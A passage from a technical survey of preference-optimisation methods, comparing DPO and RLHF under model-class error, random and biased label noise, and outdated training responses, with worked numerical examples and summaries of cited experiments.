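By the identity from the first section, β · KL(π ‖ π_β) is the regularised gap of π, so the middle column gives the term in the bound. This term approaches zero as β falls, and the KL divergence stays below 0.7, as Nika and colleagues require. But DPO does not return the best allowed policy, and the gap of the policy it returns approaches 1/3. The theorem would hold if π_θ* were the policy DPO converges to, but then lowering β would not remove the term.

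### Four combinations of strong and weak models

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO on the regularised objective, again with unlimited data and exact optimisation. A reward model is adequate if it can represent r*, and a policy model is adequate if it can represent π_β.

| Adequate models | Better method | Effect of online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Tie, both optimal | Changes only the path to the optimum |
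| Reward model only | RLHF, or a tie | Need not close the gap |
| Policy model only | DPO, or a tie | None needed, as DPO is already optimal |
| Neither | Tie if both can express the same rewards, otherwise either | Can beat both |

**Only the reward model is adequate.** RLHF learns the true reward and then searches the allowed policies for the best one. In the example above, RLHF does better than DPO only if A and B are better than C by more than 3β. Below that threshold, both methods return the uniform policy, which is the best allowed one. At β = 0.1, RLHF picks C about 0.005% of the time and DPO picks it 33% of the time.

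Sampling new responses during training does not fix this. Shi and colleagues raise the rewards to 12, 12 and 0, set β = 1 and limit u to between −2 and 2. RLHF then picks C 12% of the time, while DPO and online DPO with the PILAF sampler both stay at 33%. PILAF approximates the true objective well only when errors in the implicit reward are small, and if the policy cannot represent the reward, some of these errors stay large however long it trains.

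**Only the policy model is adequate.** Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must score C midway between A and B. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0, the best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then stays at the reference policy, while DPO reaches π_β and picks C about 0.002% of the time at β = 0.1.

**Neither the policy nor the reward model is adequate.** If the reward model can express exactly the same set of rewards as the policy can implicitly, RLHF and DPO fit the same functions to the same data and return the same policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar equivalence for any dataset if the policy class contains the exact solution.

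Online DPO can do better than either RLHF or DPO on fixed data. Shi and colleagues give A, B and C rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and the same limit on u. On fixed data, both methods pick A 59% of the time, for an expected reward of 15.8. Online DPO picks A 87% of the time, for an expected reward of 21.0. As A becomes more likely, the new data contain more comparisons between A and C and fewer between B and C, which have the opposite effect. The advantage comes from fresh labels, so RLHF could also benefit if developers refitted its reward model to new comparisons.

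When one class is larger than the other, Shi and colleagues construct examples in both directions, but some are fragile. In one, RLHF beats DPO despite having the weaker reward model, because that model contains a single function that happens to be useful. In another, a richer reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but by only about 0.000005 in the regularised objective.

### Freezing layers of GPT-2

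To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues again used GPT-2 and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They gave RLHF either the true reward itself, as the adequate reward model, or a weak reward model in which they trained only the last transformer block and the final scoring layer. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weakened, but online DPO did better when the reward model or both were weakened. Shi and colleagues attribute the result with both weakened to a reward model that was too weak even relative to the policy. When neither was weakened, RLHF's advantage grew as they multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. This fits their earlier warning about online DPO with large rewards.

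The results differ in the predicted directions, but the runs do not isolate class error. Freezing layers also changes how fast a model learns, which matters because training stopped after finitely many steps. The weak reward model learned from a finite dataset, so part of its error was statistical. If online DPO's labels come from the true reward, as they do in the theory, the comparison also favours online DPO when the reward model is weak.

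### DPO as a projection

The three-response example relies on two equally good responses whose effects cancel exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO can do worse than stand still. DPO's expected loss on a pair is the cross-entropy between the true and predicted win probabilities. Training cannot change the entropy of the true probabilities, and subtracting it leaves a KL divergence. With unlimited data, DPO therefore minimises

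Σ n(y, y′) · KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability),

where the sum is over pairs and n(y, y′) is how often judges compare y with y′. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express. If the true reward lies in that set, every divergence can be zero at once and the weights n(y, y′) do not matter. Otherwise, they decide which pairs DPO fits well and which it sacrifices.

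The paper's counterexample uses the same one-parameter policy, with logits u, −u and 0, but gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The uniform reference policy has an expected reward of 1. The results below are for β = 1.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | u | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.895 |
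| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

In the second row, most comparisons are between A and C. A usually wins, so DPO raises u, but this policy cannot make A more likely without making B, the best response, less likely. Training therefore lowers the expected reward and makes A, the second-best response, the most likely. In the third row, comparisons with B carry enough weight that DPO lowers u instead.

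The calculation uses exact win probabilities, so the counts act only as weights, and multiplying every count by a million would not change the result. Poor coverage is not the cause either, since no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

RLHF with the true reward would choose u ≈ −1.0 and earn 1.42. If it instead had to use a reward model that scores C midway between A and B, it would learn the same rewards as DPO and return the same harmful policy.

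Uneven comparisons can also push RLHF's loss above the 2ε_app bound. Let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0.3, 0.75 and 0.25, and let nearly all comparisons be between A and C. The restricted reward model then puts A 0.05 above C and B 0.05 below C. With a small enough β, an unrestricted policy almost always picks A, whose true reward is 0.45 lower than B's. The closest reward in the class would give a bound of 2ε_app = 0.275. Maximum likelihood does not find that reward, because it fits the most frequent pairs instead of minimising the largest error.

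### AuxDPO

The same paper proposes AuxDPO, which gives DPO extra variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. Each response y in the data gets a trainable offset δ(y), and the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(implicit reward difference + δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)).

Without a restriction, the offsets could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

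E[δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)] = 0,

with the expectation over the reference policy's responses. The reason comes from RLHF. When β is large, the best policy stays near the reference, and the reward affects it only through E[r(y) · ∇log π_ref(y)]. Offsets that satisfy the restriction leave this quantity unchanged, so adding them to the reward does not change RLHF's solution.

In the example, the restriction forces A and B to share one offset, while C can have its own. The offsets can then fit both comparisons with C, so the A–B pair determines u. The true reward difference between A and B is −1 and the implicit one is 2βu, so u = −0.5/β, regardless of how often judges compare each pair. The table gives expected rewards for the uneven counts of 5, 5 and 50.

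| β | DPO | AuxDPO | Best allowed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The last column shows the allowed policy with the highest regularised objective. AuxDPO matches it at β = 10, where AuxDPO's guarantee applies. At β = 1, AuxDPO improves on the reference policy about half as much as that policy does, because the optimum is too far from the reference for the approximation to hold. DPO's reward is very slightly below that of the best allowed policy at β = 10 and about 1 below it at β = 0.1.

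For language models, the researchers replaced the exact restriction with a penalty on each batch. They tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tests, they measured how often each model scored the correct or preferred answer above a wrong or rejected one, and AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. They also had the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

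| Training data | Before training | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (other questions) | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

Class error may not be the main reason for these large gains. A fully trained model with 8 billion parameters can usually fit its training comparisons, so it has little need for offsets to represent them. A separate offset for each response could also help with noisy labels, because it lets the model discount labels that are hard to fit. The experiments include no RLHF run, so they do not show whether AuxDPO gets closer to RLHF's solution.

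A further experiment fits the class-error explanation better. The researchers varied the share of trainable parameters and found that AuxDPO was significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter. The theory predicts the most benefit for such weak policies. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AuxDPO used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

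### Class error in large models

No language model can represent every policy, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. But a small error does little harm. By the earlier bound of δ²/(8β), errors of at most δ = 0.1 in the implicit reward differences lower the objective by at most 0.0125 when β = 0.1. Shi and colleagues use a bound equal to the largest error, which would give 0.1. A larger policy should reduce δ, so DPO's class error may be small in practice. The target policy can still be harder to represent than the reward, as in the sparse-reward task.

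RLHF, by contrast, is weak when its reward model cannot represent what judges value, and a larger policy does not help. Developers often use a reward model that is smaller than the policy, and Shi and colleagues cite a 6-billion-parameter reward model used with a 175-billion-parameter policy. They also suggest that a weak reward model explains why DPO beat PPO in the original DPO paper, while later studies with better reward models favoured RLHF.

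Swamy and colleagues compared the methods using a reward model and a policy that were as similar as possible. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and using the same comparisons for both. They used the DPO loss throughout, so that a change of optimiser could not explain the results. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. This is a form of RLHF because it uses no new human judgements. Online DPO in the theory of Shi and colleagues, by contrast, gets its new labels from the true reward.

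With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's. The advantage stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on more of the dataset. Class error would produce a gap that more data do not close. But the online version also won at every model size they tested, whereas a class error in the policy should shrink as models grow.

Swamy and colleagues prefer a statistical explanation, in which the reward is simpler than the policy and therefore easier to learn from limited data. If so, the gap would close with enough comparisons, but the summarisation dataset is too small to show this. Two further experiments support their explanation. The online advantage fell to about one point when the task was to write two-word summaries, and it disappeared when the reward was overlap with a human-written summary, which is as hard to predict as the summary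 is to write. However, class error could also explain both results, because a two-word policy is easier to represent and a reward model may be unable to store the human summaries.

They also varied the size of the reward model and used it to select the best of several summaries. When the reward model was much smaller than the policy, it selected summaries about as well as one of the policy's size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. For summarisation, limited reward-model capacity seems to do little harm. Shi and colleagues cite the Pythia experiments as evidence that policies need more capacity than reward models, but the size comparison does not show that a policy as small as the small reward models would be too weak.

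## Wrong or biased preference labels

Most results so far assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, but some labels are wrong. Some errors are random, as when a tired judge clicks the wrong button, and others are systematic, as when an AI judge prefers longer answers. Both kinds of error change the policy that training approaches.

### How random flips shrink rewards

Suppose judges prefer response A to response B with probability p, and an error then reverses the label with probability ε. The recorded label favours A with probability

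q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Given unlimited comparisons, both a reward model and DPO fit a reward difference of log(q/(1 − q)), which is 1.05 instead of the correct 2.20. With β = 1 and a 50/50 reference policy, the trained policy then picks A 74% of the time instead of 90%.

Random label flips at a constant rate below 50% never reverse a ranking, but they shrink large reward differences more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a very small difference shrinks by 40%, while a difference of 5 shrinks to 1.36. No fitted difference can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Lowering β cannot fully undo this shrinkage, because it scales all differences by the same factor.

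### Why rankings can survive

Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often an uncorrected model still ranks new pairs correctly. In their theory, each prompt has one right answer out of two possible tokens, and the model's representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each answer. Flipped labels put some prompts in the wrong group, which multiplies the distance between the two group averages by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change the direction from one to the other. Training can still find that direction unless sampling noise, of order 1/√N for N examples, is too large relative to the remaining distance.

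With the constant from the appendix, the guarantee holds for flip rates up to

½ − (3(2 + γ)/(2γ)) · √(log N/N),

where γ measures how tight the clusters are.

| Examples | Loose clusters (γ = 1/8) | γ = 1 | Tight clusters (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | no guarantee | no guarantee | 1% |
| 2,000 | no guarantee | 22% | 32% |
| 20,000 | no guarantee | 40% | 43% |
| 200,000 | 30% | 46% | 48% |

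Within these limits, the share of wrong rankings is at most of order exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where d is the dimension of the representations. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information and half of the rankings are wrong.

Im and Li tested this on Llama models with statements about a model's own behaviour. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points and averaged ten runs at each rate. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two answers were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". As predicted, accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the better-separated behaviour. An instruction-tuned version of the model had larger separations (19.5 and 7.2) and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model had smaller ones (10.3 and 3.3) and was less robust. DPO, IPO and a hinge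 loss all showed the same pattern.

The theorem covers only early training, before the loss has changed much. A longer run can start to fit the flipped labels. The theorem also concerns only rankings, so the reward differences can still be too small.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for a known flip rate. Let u be the implicit reward of the labelled winner minus that of the loser, so that the DPO loss is −log σ(u). Robust DPO subtracts a multiple of the loss for the reversed label:

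[−(1 − ε) · log σ(u) + ε · log σ(−u)]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. In the example, the net weight on A winning is (0.8 · 0.74 − 0.2 · 0.26)/0.6 = 0.9, the same as with clean labels.

Because log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u, the formula simplifies to

−log σ(u) − (ε/(1 − 2ε)) · u.

An earlier heuristic, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses the loss −log σ(u) + ε · u. Its extra term has the opposite sign, so cDPO shrinks the reward difference further, to 0.59 in the example. But it keeps the margin finite when each pair has only one label.

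For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between π_β and the trained policy by a multiple of

√(κd/n)/(s · β · (1 − 2ε)).

Here d is the number of features, κ measures coverage, and s is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the allowed rewards. With the correct flip rate, the error therefore goes to zero as n grows, but the bound requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels. This factor is 2.8 at 20% flips and 25 at 40%.

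The factor is exact only for evenly matched responses, and the number of labels needed can be higher for other pairs. In the example, an estimate of p from n clean labels has a variance of 0.09/n. With flips and the correction, the variance is 0.74 · 0.26/(0.6² · n), or 0.53/n, so the same precision takes 5.9 times as many labels.

The theorem also assumes bounded parameters, which matters more for robust DPO than for ordinary DPO. As the margin grows, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to it shrinks toward zero, but under robust DPO the gradient's magnitude never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε). When 40% of labels are flipped, this lower bound is 2, twice the maximum for DPO. Without bounded parameters, a flexible model can therefore lower the robust loss indefinitely, and its margins grow much faster than under DPO.

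Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. Applying robust DPO's correction for flipped labels to RLHF's reward model raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

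In the film-review test, the researchers added the flips themselves, so they knew the rate. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes the wrong rate in the two-response example, where the true rate is 20% and the correct reward difference is 2.20.

| Assumed flip rate | Difference fitted by robust DPO | Difference fitted by cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.39 | 0.81 |
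| 20% | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 30% | no finite minimum | 0.39 |

Underestimating the noise rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but overestimating it is more dangerous because the loss then has no minimum for pairs on which judges nearly always agree. *ROPO* (2024) notes that robust DPO is guaranteed to tolerate noise only if the assumed rate equals the true one, and shows that cDPO is not noise-tolerant in general.

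Developers cannot infer the flip rate from the labels for a single pair, since a 74% win rate could also come from clean labels, so they have to tune it. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% and found that 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25–30% noise in the same dataset. The two figures may be compatible, because some apparent noise could be honest disagreement, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. With the rate set to 10%, robust DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO.

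Even with a well-tuned flip rate, a correction becomes less accurate as more labels are flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations of another correction, called Copas, with its flip rate chosen from a small grid. The relative error in the parameters was 0.29 at 20% flips, 0.40 at 30% and 0.63 at 40%. The error roughly doubled between 20% and 40%, while the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the robust DPO bound triples.

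A single flip rate may also be the wrong model. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flip depends on the content of the pair, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also lets it depend on which response should have won. Such flips can introduce a systematic bias that reverses a ranking. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 55% of the time, but errors reverse 30% of the labels that favour the shorter answer and only 10% of those that favour the longer one. The longer answer then wins 57% of the recorded comparisons.

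### Correcting a biased AI judge

AI judges are cheap but often have such biases. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine N comparisons labelled by an AI judge with a smaller set of n comparisons labelled by people. The AI judge labels the human set too, which shows how its labels differ from theirs. Debiased DPO (DB-DPO) minimises

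The corrected loss is the average loss on the AI set minus a correction term. The correction is the weighted average, over the human set, of the loss with the AI label minus the loss with the human label.

The weights correct for differences in how the two sets of responses were generated. A pair gets more weight if the policy that generated the responses in the AI set was more likely to produce it than the source of the human set was.

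For example, suppose people prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time and the AI judge prefers it 40% of the time. Training on AI labels alone gives a reward difference of −0.41 instead of 0.41, however many labels there are. On the human-labelled set, the judge picks the shorter answer 20 percentage points less often than people do. Correcting for this difference brings the estimate back to 60%, without any model of what causes the bias.

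Under their stronger set of conditions, Xia and colleagues bound the difference in expected reward between the regularised optimum and the trained policy by a multiple of

(1/(βc)) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · ‖ŵ − w‖].

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, ν is the rate at which the AI judge and people disagree, and ‖ŵ − w‖ is the error in the estimated weights. The constant c is a lower bound on the reference policy's probability for any response. For a language model, c is so small that the bound as a whole is useless, but the relative sizes of the terms are still informative.

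Adding more AI labels reduces only the √(v/N) term. The table gives the sum in brackets for v = 10, n = 2,000, ν = 0.35 and exact weights.

| AI labels | Term from AI labels | Term from human labels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.071 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| 20,000 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.064 |
| 200,000 | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

The two terms are equal at N = n/ν, or about 5,700 AI labels. Beyond that point, more human labels or a judge that agrees with people more often would help more than additional AI labels. An error of 0.1 in the weights would add another 0.059, which more AI labels cannot remove.

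The bound may also overstate the value of the AI labels. In the 60/40 example, a human label has a variance of 0.24. If the AI judge's choice is independent of the human's, the difference between their labels has a variance of 0.48, so the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. The corrected estimate is more precise only if the AI and human labels disagree on fewer than 28% of comparisons.

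Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO with deliberately biased AI judges, which disagreed with the target labels 33–37% of the time. The "human" labels came from stronger AI models and made up a fifth of the data. The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews and against responses in the dataset for the other tasks.

| Task | Judge's bias | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
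|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Favours the first response | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Favours length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Favours text it finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The last column uses target labels for the whole dataset. DB-DPO closes about 30% to 55% of the gap, although each result comes from a single training run. On summaries, raising the share of target labels from 5% to 30% lifted DB-DPO's win rate from 69.5% to 76.3%. The experiments do not include DPO trained on only the fifth of the data with target labels, a simpler method that might do just as well with this much disagreement.

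### When further optimisation is wasted

These bounds assume exact minimisation. Xia and colleagues show that if training stops with the DB-DPO loss within ε_opt of its minimum, the bound gains a term of order √ε_opt/(βc). The square root comes from the curvature argument in the first section.

Every term is divided by βc, so we can compare √ε_opt directly with the sum in brackets. The table continues the example with 20,000 AI labels, where that sum is 0.064.

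| ε_opt | Optimisation term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.164 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.096 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.074 |
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.067 |

If each step removes 1% of the excess loss, each row takes 229 more steps than the one before. The first 229 steps reduce the total by 0.068, the next by 0.022 and the next by 0.007. Further optimisation is therefore largely wasted once ε_opt is well below v/N + vν/n, which is about 0.002 here. Under weaker conditions, Xia and colleagues prove only a bound with fourth roots in place of the first two square roots. The statistical terms then add up to 0.35, so even a tolerance of 0.001 is more precise than necessary.

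Xia and colleagues do not prove how quickly ε_opt falls, and for a flexible model the loss may have no minimum. Where the AI and human labels differ, the correction is linear in the implicit reward difference, as in robust DPO, so the loss can decrease without limit. The theorem assumes bounded rewards, which prevents this.

### Correct labels for outdated responses

Accurate labels can also produce a wrong reward model if they cover responses that the policy no longer gives. Suppose the true reward of an answer of length x is −(x − 2)², but the reward model can only represent a straight line. If the labelled answers have lengths near 1, the best-fitting line slopes upwards, so training makes answers longer. Once answers reach a length of 3, shorter ones are better, but the reward model still scores longer ones higher. This is a class error, so more labels for the old responses would not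 correct it.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model during training without collecting new responses or labels. They multiply the loss on each pair by

π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)/(π₁(y_w | x) · π₁(y_l | x)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ the one that produced the data. Pairs that resemble the current policy's responses then count for more. As the number of comparisons n grows, the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses approaches the lowest its class allows. The error bound is of order W/√n for a reward model of bounded complexity, where W is the largest weight. The guarantee covers the reward model at a given policy, and Ackermann and colleagues note that training need not converge to the best policy.

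W can be enormous for language models. If two 50-token responses have each become 10% more likely per token, their pair has a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which reduces 14,000 to about 1.01. They refit the reward model only once or twice, and each time they replace the reference policy with the current one.

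The table gives win rates against reference responses, with an existing reward model as both the source of the labels and the final judge.

| Model and task | Standard RLHF | With two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
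| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but reweighting may explain little of them. In a separate run on Pythia 1B, standard RLHF reached 59.6%, and moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Because the flattened weights are all close to one, even the remaining gain may come from retraining the reward model rather than from correcting for the change in policy.
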